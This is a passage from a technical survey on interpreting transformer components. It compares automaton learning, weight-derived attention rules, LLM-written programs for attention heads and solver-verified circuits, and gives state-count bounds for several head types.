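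Each arrow in such a system means that a feature usually fires on some token and usually makes another token likely. A DFA, however, needs exactly one next state for every symbol in every state. The Chinese system doesn't specify what happens if a whole character follows the first part of another. The model rarely generates that sequence, but a user can type it. If feature 1 still fires as usual, the latest token alone determines the state, as in the one-layer transformers that never learned a garbage state for brackets. An L\* query containing the sequence would show whether this happens.

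Counterexamples to the generation loop would have to come from text that the model writes, so the experimenter could sample continuations and look for the first token at which the active features differ from the diagram. The HTML system is already known not to cover what happens after the model writes "href", the start of a link. Bhattamishra and colleagues' method for truncated support suits this task better than L\* on a single feature because it learns which tokens a model can write next. The experimenter could then check whether prefixes that lead to the same DFA state also activate the same feature.

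Most of these examples come from the smallest dictionary, which has 512 features. The diagrams become much more complicated with larger dictionaries, even though the model is the same.

### Strong, weak and absent activation

Neuron to Graph computes its scores on the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, and counts any activation below half the maximum as inactive. Bricken and colleagues show that a description can be much less accurate at lower activations. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Arabic's share of those tokens is 98% for activations above 5, but only 25% when the feature is barely active. The feature also misses some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", on which a second feature fires.

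With the threshold at zero, L\* would have to account for all the weak firings on other text, and irregular ones could add many states. A threshold of 5 would avoid this but treat weak activations as zero. A third option is to leave all weak activations unlabelled, not just those near the threshold, and require the automaton to match only the strong and zero ones. Bricken and colleagues give some support for this, because in their one-layer model a feature's effect on the predictions is roughly proportional to its activation. They add that the argument is less certain for deeper models.

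Gao and colleagues built and tested their tries on random nonzero activations, which is a harder test than using the strongest ones. They show two features. For one whose sample texts are about pranks and puns, the trie had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For the other, which appears among dates, times and serial numbers, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.05. A search for counterexamples would have a different task in each case, because the first trie needs more paths and the second hardly captures its feature at all.

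The tokens on which a neuron stays silent are the easiest to predict, and accuracy on them is easy to overrate. In an earlier test on 50 neurons per layer, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) scored silent tokens separately, and the tries correctly predicted 99% to 100% of them. For a neuron that rarely fires, however, even a 1% error rate on silent tokens in ordinary text would produce far more false alarms than real firings. The test used only passages that strongly activate each neuron, so it didn't measure the error rate on ordinary text.

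English descriptions with the same fault can also score well when the score is based on recall. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from OpenAI's work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that said it fires on every "stop" received a high score. One membership query with "stop" in another phrase would have exposed the error.

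## Attention heads replaced by rules and programs

Neuron to Graph and semantic regexes both start from texts that activate a component, so they miss any condition those texts don't reveal. An attention head's trained weights show which tokens would raise or lower its output, even if no sampled text contains them. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derive rules from these weights. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) work from examples instead. They have a language model write a Python program for each head, then run the transformer with the programs' attention patterns in place of the heads' own. Neither method uses automaton learning.

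### Rules from a head's weights

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They describe each output feature in terms of input features, which come from an existing autoencoder for the vectors that the head reads. Two scores connect them:

- The value score of an input feature *k* measures how much the output feature rises when the head takes information from a token with feature *k*.
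- The attention score of a pair (*q*, *k*) measures how strongly a current token with feature *q* attends to an earlier token with feature *k*.

If $d_k$ is the direction of input feature *k* and $u$ the direction of the output feature, the scores are

$$\text{value}(k) = d_k^\top W_V^\top u, \qquad \text{attention}(q,k) = d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_k.$$

$W_V$ is the value matrix introduced earlier, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the trained matrices that determine the attention weights. If both scores are high, the pair gives a skip-gram rule, in which the output feature fires when the current token has feature *q* and an earlier token has feature *k*. Elhage and colleagues described such patterns for single tokens in 2021.

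The 24,576 input features form about 604 million pairs. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 features with the highest attention scores. They then rank these 10,000 pairs, either by the product of the two scores or by each pair's influence on the output feature in a small set of texts.

One feature in the first layer fires on "then" in passages such as "If you want to take the risk, then". "If" has the highest value score, 0.139, and "then" has the highest attention score with "If", 0.132. The single skip-gram "If ... then" explains most of the feature's behaviour.

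An absence rule describes a token that stops a feature from firing. Another first-layer feature fires on "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but not if the text contains "twitter". The scores for "com" as the current token show why:

| Earlier token | Attention score | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

A head's attention weights add up to one, so any attention that "twitter" receives reduces the amount left for the other tokens, including "://". The slightly negative value score of "twitter" matters much less. If these were the only two tokens, "twitter" would need 17 times as much attention as "://" to push the sum below zero. Absence rules are therefore a matter of degree. When Friedman and colleagues put one to four copies of a distracting token at the start of a text, the average activation fell further with each copy.

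A list of the strongest activations would never include such a token, yet 5% to 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram also contain a distractor for it. Over a quarter of first-layer features have an absence rule according to the paper's abstract, or over a third according to its introduction, and the share grows in later layers.

Counting rules depend on how often a token appears. A third first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Friedman and colleagues found only a few such rules. A DFA can count up to a fixed limit, but it can't compare two counts that grow without limit.

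Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, apply a similar decomposition to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, but one prompt at a time. On one prompt, the model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", partly because some heads look for a feature that stands for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed this feature from what those heads could match at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunts' names instead, which confirms that the feature pair matters on that prompt. The method also gives scores for competing tokens, but a person still has to find the ones that divert attention.

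### A rule as an automaton

The "If … then" rule corresponds to a DFA with three states and three symbols. Only the Firing state accepts.

| State | Text so far | On "If" | On "then" | On any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no "If" | Waiting | Start | Start |
| Waiting | contains "If", latest token is not "then" | Waiting | Firing | Waiting |
| Firing | contains "If", latest token is "then" | Waiting | Firing | Waiting |

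The loop at the Waiting state allows any distance between the two words, which a trie from Neuron to Graph cannot do. If "twitter" completely suppressed the web-address feature, the feature's DFA would need a fourth state that it enters on "twitter" and never leaves.

Rules extracted from the weights could also help L\* by showing which tokens need their own symbols. Each distractor can be used to form a query that may refute a hypothesis based only on activating texts.

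But combining many rules in one DFA can require a huge number of states. Suppose a feature has *m* rules, each with a different earlier token and a different current token. The DFA has to track which of the *m* earlier tokens have appeared, and whether the latest token completes a rule. That takes $2^{m+1}-1$ states, or 2,047 for ten rules and about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ for 100. If all 100 rules share the earlier token "If", three states are still enough. Real features are probably somewhere in between. One that fires in texts about cars has "vehicle" and "vehicles" as earlier tokens, and both pair with "sober" and "cruise".

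A set of 100 three-state machines, with 300 states in total, would describe even the worst case. The machines read the text in parallel, and the feature fires if any of them accepts. L\* would not find this description, because it learns a single machine.

### How well the rules predict

Friedman and colleagues tested 100 features per head. For each feature, they took the texts that activated it most and an equal number of random texts that did not activate it, then used the skip-gram rules to predict whether it was active at one chosen token. They conclude that around 100 rules describe most features well. Features in later layers need more rules and still have lower scores.

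Friedman and colleagues plot precision and recall without listing the values. Their test is fairly easy because half the texts are positive, so a rule that always predicts firing has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. They also note that the test favours recall, since random silent texts rarely resemble the activating ones. Few silent texts would contain "://", "twitter" and "com" together, for example, so omitting an absence rule seldom lowers the score.

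In the first layer, an input vector identifies a token, so the rules describe the text directly. In later layers, the rules refer to features that must themselves be described. A correct rule for a head in these layers may therefore not be enough to predict from the text when the output feature will fire.

### Programs written from examples

Hayes and colleagues describe a head by its attention matrix, which records how much weight each token gives to every token it can attend to. Their method has five steps:

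1. Run the model on short, simple stories from the TinyStories dataset and record the head's attention matrices.
2. Summarise the largest weights in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, and ask Claude Sonnet 4 to write a Python function that predicts the matrix from the sentence alone.
3. Score the function against the real matrices. A function that does not run scores zero.
4. Show the language model the function's best and worst predictions, ask for one revision, and keep whichever version does better on new stories.
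5. Try the programs written for other heads as well, and choose the one with the highest score.

The programs can be very simple. *ViewLLM*, published by Hayes, Andreas and Li at an early stage of the project, describes one that makes nearly every token attend to the next one and another that follows the grammatical links between the words of a sentence.

The final library contains 1,664 programs, one for each head of BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. The language model wrote fewer than 4,000 candidates for about $150, or nine cents per head.

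For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. Choosing that program raised the average score by 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.39 for TinyLlama. The language model therefore seldom wrote the best available program from a head's own examples. Most of the success comes from having many common patterns to try.

### What the overlap score measures

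The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the real matrix $A$ and the predicted matrix $\hat{A}$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat{A}_{ij})}.$$

Each row of both matrices adds up to one. If the program puts a share *d* of the attention on the wrong tokens, the numerator is proportional to 1 − *d* and the denominator to 1 + *d*, so

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1-d}{1+d}.$$

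The best programs have a mean IoU of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. By this formula, they misplace an average of at least 18%, 15% and 12% of the attention, respectively. Scores are much lower for BERT, which reads text in both directions.

These averages are somewhat uncertain. The paper's appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. It also describes Llama-3B's scores as moderate compared with GPT-2's, although Llama-3B has the higher average in the main text. Hayes and colleagues suggest that heads in larger models are more specialised and therefore easier to describe, but this explanation depends on the averages being right.

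A simple program can also score well. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token of the text, a program that puts all its attention there has an IoU of 0.8/1.2, or 67%. Programs of this kind are the best match for a substantial share of GPT-2's heads. Hayes and colleagues compare their programs with uniform attention and with attention to randomly chosen tokens, but not with a program that always chooses the first token, so it is unclear how much the other programs add.

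### Deleting heads instead of replacing them

To test whether the programs preserve a head's function, Hayes and colleagues inserted the programs' matrices into the running model, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the average increase in perplexity was as low as 16% on TinyStories, the dataset used to write the programs.

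The program replaces only the attention weights $A_{ij}$ in the formula for a head's output. The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which hold half of the head's parameters in GPT-2, still determine what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends to a token. A program can therefore preserve the model's performance without describing what the head contributes to it.

Hayes and colleagues compared the programs with two alternatives. The first gave each head a program from the wrong category, and perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced. This shows that the model is sensitive to bad attention patterns, but the comparison is a weak standard for the programs because misdirected attention can be worse than none. The second alternative, deleting the heads by setting their output to zero, is a fairer comparison.

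In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs did at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two did not visibly differ until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. For those heads, the small rise in perplexity after replacement is not evidence that the programs are right, since deleting the heads raised it about as little.

The question-answering tests are even less informative. Hayes and colleagues report that programs can replace 30% to 40% of heads without a significant loss of accuracy. But simply deleting heads gives almost the same accuracy until about half of them are gone in GPT-2, or about a third in TinyLlama. Each test also has only 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

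Other work explains why deleting heads can do so little harm. Attention weights must add up to one even when a head has nothing useful to attend to, and many heads then attend to the first token. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that, on average across 14 models, they could set more than 12% of the heads to zero while keeping accuracy on a broad knowledge test within 1% of the original. These heads varied with the input and were best identified by their small outputs, which attention patterns alone do not reveal. A program can therefore match such a head's attention perfectly without explaining anything that affects the model.

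Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, permanently removed the heads that attend most to the first token:

| Model | Heads removed | Average accuracy before and after | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 → 0.643 | 15% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 → 0.694 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 → 0.631 | 167% |

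In the last row, perplexity more than doubles while accuracy falls by only about four points. This is another reason to give more weight to perplexity than to question-answering accuracy when judging a surrogate.

Even where replacing a head with a program works better than deleting it, the program may only be preserving a constant. If every text begins with the same special token, the vector at that position is the same in every text, because there are no earlier tokens to affect it. A head that attends only to that token therefore writes the same vector at every position. Deleting the head removes that vector, while a program that attends to the first token keeps it. Replacing the head's output with a constant could give the same result.

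A fixed attention pattern that ignores the words would be a second useful comparison. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) reports that several pretrained transformers lost little or no accuracy when half of their attention matrices were replaced by averages over many inputs. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, did the same for a quarter of the heads in a language model with 124 million parameters, choosing those whose patterns varied least. Perplexity rose by 8.2% when they made the change after training. When they made it halfway through and continued training, perplexity rose by only 0.66%, compared with 0.81% for deleting the same heads.

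The 8.2% isn't directly comparable to Hayes and colleagues' 16%, because the models, texts and chosen heads all differ. But the 8.2% result shows that a pattern based on position alone can preserve much of a model's performance. Few of Li and colleagues' heads attended mainly to the first token, since on average it received only 0.023% of their attention.

A stronger test of the programs would start with the heads whose deletion harms the model most, and compare each program with a constant output and with the head's average pattern. A program that did better than both would have captured something about how the head responds to the text.

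### Program synthesis compared with query learning

A program written from examples and an automaton learned by L\* have different strengths.

| | Programs written from examples | L\* with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | about nine cents per head | about 740,000 queries for 86 states and 100 token classes |
| What it can express | counts, copying, grammar and continuous weights | finitely many states and output labels |
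| Search for counterexamples | one revision, using the worst predictions in a sample | repeated until the tests find no more |
| Guarantee | none beyond a score on sampled stories | PAC, or exact if the number of states has a known limit |

At a thousand queries per second, L\* would take about 12 minutes in this example, so running time is not the main difference. The algorithm would take far longer with the full vocabulary, or if the head had no small automaton.

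Python is much more expressive than a DFA. A few lines can specify that a head attends to every earlier copy of the current word, whatever that word is. But this expressiveness also makes programs harder to check. An algorithm can always determine whether two DFAs accept the same strings, but no algorithm can determine whether two Python programs are equivalent in every case.

Some of the programs may also be less transparent than they look. They can call spaCy, a library whose standard grammatical parsers are neural networks. A parser that reads the whole sentence can let later words affect the predicted attention of an earlier token. A head in a left-to-right model has no access to those later words, so such a program cannot describe it exactly.

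The search for counterexamples would be easy to improve. A program predicts an attention matrix for any sentence, so it can serve as the hypothesis in an equivalence test. The experimenter could change words, lengthen sentences or insert the distractors found by Friedman and colleagues' method, then return the worst failures to the language model, repeating as needed. Because the predicted and actual weights almost never match exactly, the experimenter would have to count a text as a counterexample only if the program misplaces more than, say, 10% of the attention.

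Testing can also give a statistical guarantee, however the program was written. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 1,060 new random texts are enough to estimate the average share of misplaced attention to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. Like a PAC guarantee, this would hold only for the kind of text sampled. A guarantee for every text in a domain needs a program simple enough for a solver to analyse.

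In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues rewrite a small transformer as a program and then simplify it. The initial program gives the same output as the model on every input, provided that the model's normalisation steps can be replaced by linear ones. It includes the value path that Hayes and colleagues leave in the network. Its size grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the method removes parts that have little effect and tries to replace others with simple operations. The simplified program is no longer exact, but the method accepts it if it matches every prediction the model makes on at least 90% of the test inputs. The method fails on models that can't handle inputs longer than those in training.

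## A program head checked by a solver

Hayes and colleagues' programs only approximate the attention patterns they replace. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) aimed for exact agreement. Somani built a language model the size of GPT-2 small in which a short program determines which tokens one attention head attends to, and proved that the circuit containing this head picks the right closing quotation mark on each of 1,280 prompts. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a complete, verified description of an attention head, although Somani modified the head.

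### What the solver proves

A circuit is a selection of a model's components together with the connections, or edges, between them. Somani sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Each prompt contains an open quotation, and the circuit's decision $d(x)$ on prompt $x$ is the closing mark, single or double, that gets the higher score. The comparison leaves out all other tokens. Let $D$ be a finite set of prompts and $P(x)$ the answer of a reference program, here the mark that matches the opening one. Somani defines four properties:

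- Equivalence: $d(x) = P(x)$ for every prompt in $D$.
- Edge necessity: for every edge in the circuit, removing it changes the decision on at least one prompt in $D$.
- Invariance: $d(x) = d(x')$ whenever two prompts differ only in ways that shouldn't matter for the task.
- Robustness: the decision stays the same if every number in the circuit's final residual-stream vector shifts by up to ε.

To prove a property, Somani translates the circuit into equations and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For equivalence, the conditions describe a prompt in $D$ on which $d(x) \neq P(x)$. Any such prompt the solver finds is a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", it has shown that no such prompt exists. It can also return "unknown", which proves nothing either way.

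Somani first tried this on a model with about 8,000 parameters. The solver proved all four properties for a quotation circuit with three edges and a bracket circuit with six, each on 128 short sequences.

### Making a larger model checkable

Several standard parts of a transformer are hard to express in a form solvers can handle. Softmax attention uses exponentials, so Somani trained the larger model with sparsemax, which gives the attention weights closest to the raw scores while adding up to one. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Sparsemax is linear as long as the same positions keep nonzero weights. Somani also replaced the neurons' curved activation function with one made of two straight lines.

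Normalisation is another obstacle, because it divides each vector by that vector's own standard deviation. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, had removed this step from every GPT-2 model by further training, which raised prediction loss slightly (by 0.03 for the largest). Somani did the same with all 25 normalisation steps, replacing each standard deviation with a fixed number, and the loss rose by 0.0087. Dividing by a fixed number is linear, so it can become part of the next weight matrix.

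The attention scores remained a problem. A head computes them by multiplying queries by keys, and both depend on the input, so the solver has to reason about products of unknown quantities. This made direct verification intractable at GPT-2 size, so Somani replaced the scoring with a program.

### Finding a circuit to replace

Somani first looked for small circuits that already gave the right answer every time. The second task was to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. In each round, Somani selected a circuit using one set of prompts and tested it once on new prompts.

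| Round | Prompts for selection | New prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The final quote circuit has 17 edges and made one mistake. The final bracket circuit made none, but it has 340 edges and includes all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly narrows down where the behaviour comes from.

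Both tasks require finding the opening mark and copying its type. Renaming the symbols would turn an automaton for one into an automaton for the other. The difference must therefore lie in how the model spreads the work over its components, and a small automaton for a behaviour is not evidence that only a few components produce it.

After round C, Somani stopped trying to find a circuit that would also be exact on unseen prompts. Somani used the 1,280 quotation prompts from that round as the declared domain $D$ and held none back for testing.

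### Why retraining went around the program

The quote circuit relied on two heads, 7.11 and 9.0 (layer.head). For each head, Somani searched for a program that selects tokens using only their identities and positions. Like Hayes and colleagues' programs, this program replaces $W_Q$ and $W_K$ but keeps $W_V$ and $W_O$.

With the programs installed, the model made 23 errors on $D$. Somani then retrained the whole model to adapt it to the programs. Two attempts of 10,000 steps each did not reach exact agreement, but a corrected and extended run did. After that run, however, deleting both programs changed none of the model's decisions.

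Somani found the reason by testing the model from before the programs were added. With both heads deleted, it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts right, so another route through the model could already produce most of the right answers. Training rewards right answers regardless of which components produce them, so extending this route to the other 24 prompts was enough. Extra loss terms meant to suppress the route made the model less confident in the right answer but didn't change its answers.

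Backup routes are common in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disable one attention layer, another often compensates, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds that models partly compensate for many heads when each is disabled on its own. In the essay *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani expected formal search to expose any bypass by finding a counterexample. In this case, deleting the heads revealed the bypass. Comparing the retrained model's answers with the reference program would have found no counterexample, because the bypass also gave the right answers.

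Somani froze every parameter except those that act on the programs' own output. Deleting the programs therefore removes everything that training changed, and the rest of the model computes exactly what it did before. This design ensures, without any test, that training can't create a new bypass. Two adjustable numbers, one for the strength of each head's output, were enough to get all 1,280 decisions right. Somani kept a version that adjusts $W_V$ and $W_O$ in full because its perplexity was slightly lower than that of the two-number version. It was 25.57, compared with 24.67 before the programs went in.

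However, the old bypass is still there. With both program heads deleted, the finished model gets the same 1,256 prompts right, so only 24 of its decisions depend on those heads.

### The three-edge circuit

When Somani extracted the circuit again, head 9.0 turned out to be unnecessary. Three edges remained:

embedding → first MLP → program head 7.11 → output scores

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a similar circuit in a model trained with most of its weights at zero. An early MLP detects quotation marks and their type, and a later head copies the type to the position where the quotation should close.

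The solver-based check confirmed all four properties on $D$ in 66.61 seconds. Combining the circuit's weights took about 16 seconds, and each prompt then took about 0.04 seconds. For a given prompt, the program's choice of tokens is fixed, and so is the straight line that each neuron's input falls on. Only arithmetic with exact fractions remains, so the solver did not have to search. An earlier encoding without this shortcut took 494 seconds to set up for a single prompt.

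Without normalisation at the end, robustness also reduces to a formula. Let $m(x)$ be the lead of the winning mark over the other, and let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weight vectors that produce their two scores. If every entry of the final vector shifts by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between $w_1$ and $w_2$. The decision is therefore safe for shifts smaller than

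$$\rho(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert_1}.$$

Over the 1,280 prompts, this limit ranges from 0.015 to 0.036, so every prompt passes at Somani's ε of 0.01. A shift of 0.01 is small compared with the standard deviation of the entries in the full model's vectors, which is about 0.3 near the output. The components outside the circuit presumably add much more than 0.01 to the vector, so the result doesn't show that the circuit's decision would hold in the full model.

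### What enumeration would have shown

Somani acknowledges that running all 1,280 prompts is enough to check equivalence. Doing so would also check invariance and edge necessity, though both follow from equivalence here. If the reference program gives two prompts the same answer, an equivalent circuit does too. Because the three edges form a single chain, removing any one of them cuts the output off from the text. The circuit should then give every prompt the same answer, which is wrong for half of them. This fits Somani's result of exactly 640 changed decisions for each edge.

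Edge necessity is more informative for circuits with several branches, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuit is as small as possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with three components that output the bits $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The circuit outputs 1 if an odd number of these bits are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is always $x_2$. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of $x_1$ leaves a smaller circuit that still works.

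Of the four properties, only robustness covers infinitely many cases, and here a formula was enough to prove it. A solver is more useful when the domain is continuous or too large to list. Hadad and colleagues encode a vision network and its circuit together, with the same unknown image as input, and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs for every image within a small distance of a given one. When a claim fails, a solver also returns an input that violates it. In Somani's work, the solver found a counterexample to the quote circuit among synthetic inputs of at most three tokens, which lie outside $D$.

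### An automaton as the reference program

A Moore machine with three states could replace Somani's reference program.

| State | On a single mark | On a double mark | On any other token | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark yet | Single | Double | No mark yet | none |
| Single | ? | ? | Single | single mark |
| Double | ? | ? | Double | double mark |

To check it on $D$, a researcher would run the machine on every prompt and compare its answers with the circuit's. For a larger domain, the solver could treat the tokens as unknowns, with one equation per position:

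$$s_i = \delta(s_{i-1}, x_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the machine's state after token $x_i$, and δ is its transition function. The solver then searches for a string on which the circuit's decision differs from the output of the machine's last state. This search serves as the equivalence query that L\* needs. Its result is certain on the declared domain, whereas random tests give only a PAC guarantee.

The domain may leave parts of the machine undetermined. If each prompt contains only the opening mark, no prompt uses the four transitions shown as question marks. All 81 ways of filling them in give machines that match the circuit on $D$. A head that attends to the first quotation mark would also be indistinguishable from one that attends to the latest, although the two disagree when a text contains a single mark followed by a double one.

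L\* would determine these transitions by querying strings outside $D$, where the circuit may not follow any sensible rule. In a separate experiment, Somani fitted a program to a quote circuit from a weight-sparse model, and the two agreed on every example in the dataset. The solver then found an input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program chose a double mark and the circuit chose a single one. As with the recurrent networks, L\* would build the circuit's mistake into its machine.

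The three-edge circuit could probably support a claim about far more than 1,280 prompts. If its program always attends to exactly one token, the decision depends only on that token and its position, because the first MLP has no other input. Ten tokens that contain a quotation mark and 1,024 positions would give 10,240 cases, which would take about seven minutes to check at the speed of Somani's verification. The proof would also have to show that the program always selects the token that determines the machine's state. The three-token counterexample shows that the claim would need some exceptions.

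Both the selection rule and the machine are short programs, so a proof for texts of any length may be feasible. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, compare programs in C-RASP, a small language for expressing what transformers can compute. They translate two programs into a form that a model checker can analyse for inputs of every length. If the programs differ, the checker returns a counterexample, which guides the search for a better candidate, much as in L\*. For 15 of 18 benchmark languages, this loop produced a program with a proof of equivalence within 300 seconds. A DFA would be easy to add, since it needs only one variable that updates from its previous value.

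Equivalence of C-RASP programs is undecidable in general, so the checker can't succeed on every pair. The outlook is worse for a head that still has its neural scoring. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that, under standard assumptions, checking the equivalence of two transformers takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case, even if each head attends to only one position.

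Rounding leaves another gap, because the proofs use exact fractions and the model runs on rounded numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of a computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour to match. These networks misled every verifier the three researchers tested. Somani measured a difference of at most about $10^{-8}$ between the exact scores and the computed ones, but this does not prove that the difference is always that small.

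In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) close this gap for small networks whose weights a language model wrote. One of their methods bounds the rounding error layer by layer and checks that the winning answer leads by more than that bound. To certify a recurrent network that finds genes in DNA sequences of any length, they also list the three states the network can reach and check each one. The same method of bounding rounding error could probably work for Somani's circuit, which has only one MLP and one head.

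Even with all of these proofs, the automaton would describe only the circuit's choice between two tokens, not the vector that head 7.11 writes. It also would not describe the original trained head, because Somani does not claim that the original attention follows the program.

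## Components that need counts or large memory

A three-state machine would be enough for Somani's quotation circuit, but other well-known attention heads need far more states. Every component with finitely many output labels has a finite automaton that describes it, and the Myhill–Nerode argument shows how many states the smallest one has.

### The states that three heads need

A Moore machine for a head that attends to the previous token has to store the last two tokens in its state. With a vocabulary of $k$ tokens, this takes $k^2$ states, plus a few for very short texts. For GPT-2, that is about 2.5 billion states. A Mealy machine, which puts outputs on transitions instead of states, needs only about $k$ states but still has $k^2$ transitions to list.

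An idealised induction head outputs the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, although real heads may spread their attention over several earlier occurrences. A finite-state machine for the idealised head must store which token last followed each token, which takes at least $k^{k-1}$ states for a vocabulary of $k$ tokens.

To see why, we can take a text that contains all $k$ tokens and draw an arrow from each token, except the current one, to the token that followed its latest occurrence. Each arrow leads to a token whose latest occurrence comes later in the text, so the arrows can't form a loop and every path ends at the current token. The arrows therefore form a tree with the current token as its root.

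Every possible tree arises from some text. We can construct one by listing the tokens other than the root so that each comes before the token it points to, then writing each token followed by its target. The tree a → b → c gives abbc, and the tree in which a and b both point to c gives acbc. Any other occurrence of a token is as the target of a token listed earlier, so its latest occurrence is the one followed by its own target. The last token in the list can only point to the root, so the text ends with the root.

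Appending one token is enough to distinguish any two different trees. If the roots are the same but some token *a* points to different tokens in the two trees, appending *a* makes the head output those different tokens. If the roots differ, appending the root of the first tree distinguishes them. That token then occurs twice in a row in the first tree's text, so the head outputs it again. After the second tree's text, the head outputs something else, because no arrow leads from a token to itself.

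By Cayley's formula, $k$ labelled points can form $k^{k-1}$ rooted trees, so ten tokens require a billion states. L\* has to test every transition from every state, which would take ten billion queries, or almost four months at a thousand per second. GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens hardly helps, because all of the about $10^{1384}$ trees over 512 tokens fit within it. Grouping tokens into classes also fails, because the head's output depends on whether two tokens are identical.

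The third head attends equally to all positions, and its output shows whether the text contains more a's than b's. For texts of up to $N$ symbols, where $N$ is even, the smallest DFA has $N+1$ states, one for each difference from $-N/2$ to $N/2$. For example, aa and aaa need different states because adding bb produces a tie in the first case and a majority of a's in the second. Larger differences need no extra states, because too few symbols remain to reverse the majority. For GPT-2's maximum input length of 1,024, the DFA has 1,025 states. L\* could learn this DFA, but the rule is easier to understand as a single inequality than as a table of states.

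The gap between a transformer and its smallest automaton can be even wider. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that some transformers can count up to $2^{2^N}$ although their own size grows only polynomially with $N$. For $N = 10$, that is about $10^{308}$. Their transformers use fixed precision and attend to one position at a time. Recurrent networks with fixed precision can't count that high at polynomial size, because a hidden state of $D$ numbers with $p$ bits each has at most $2^{pD}$ values.

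### Registers, counters and lookup tables

Symbolic automata have conditions on their transitions, such as "any token except 'Hello' and 'Tom'". For the "Tom" feature, such conditions reduce more than 150,000 transitions to nine. Learners that refine their own token groups can find these conditions. However, symbolic automata don't reduce the number of states, so they don't solve the problem for any of the three heads.

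A register automaton can also store a fixed number of tokens and compare new tokens with them. Two registers are enough for the previous-token head, whatever the size of the vocabulary. The learner has to determine which earlier tokens matter. It replaces one token in a query with a token that occurs nowhere else, and checks whether this changes the output after some continuation. If it does, the machine must store the original token. Tomte, the tool by Aarts and colleagues, learns systems of this kind. The method works best when a component's behavior depends only on which tokens are equal. If a head attends less to punctuation, for instance, the machine needs separate rules for punctuation marks.

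Adding registers doesn't produce a small automaton for the induction head, because the number of registers needed grows with the number of different tokens in the text. With 500 different tokens, the automaton would need hundreds of registers and would store something close to a copy of the text. A small register automaton could describe the head on a restricted domain, such as texts containing only five different names. For unrestricted text, the natural description is a program with a lookup table. At each step, the program records the new token as the successor of the previous one, then outputs the successor stored for the new token.

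The majority head needs a counter that goes up by one on a and down by one on b. Researchers have extended L\* to automata with one counter. Automata with two counters are much harder to handle, because no procedure can decide in general whether two of them are equivalent.

### Why a two-state rule can be hard

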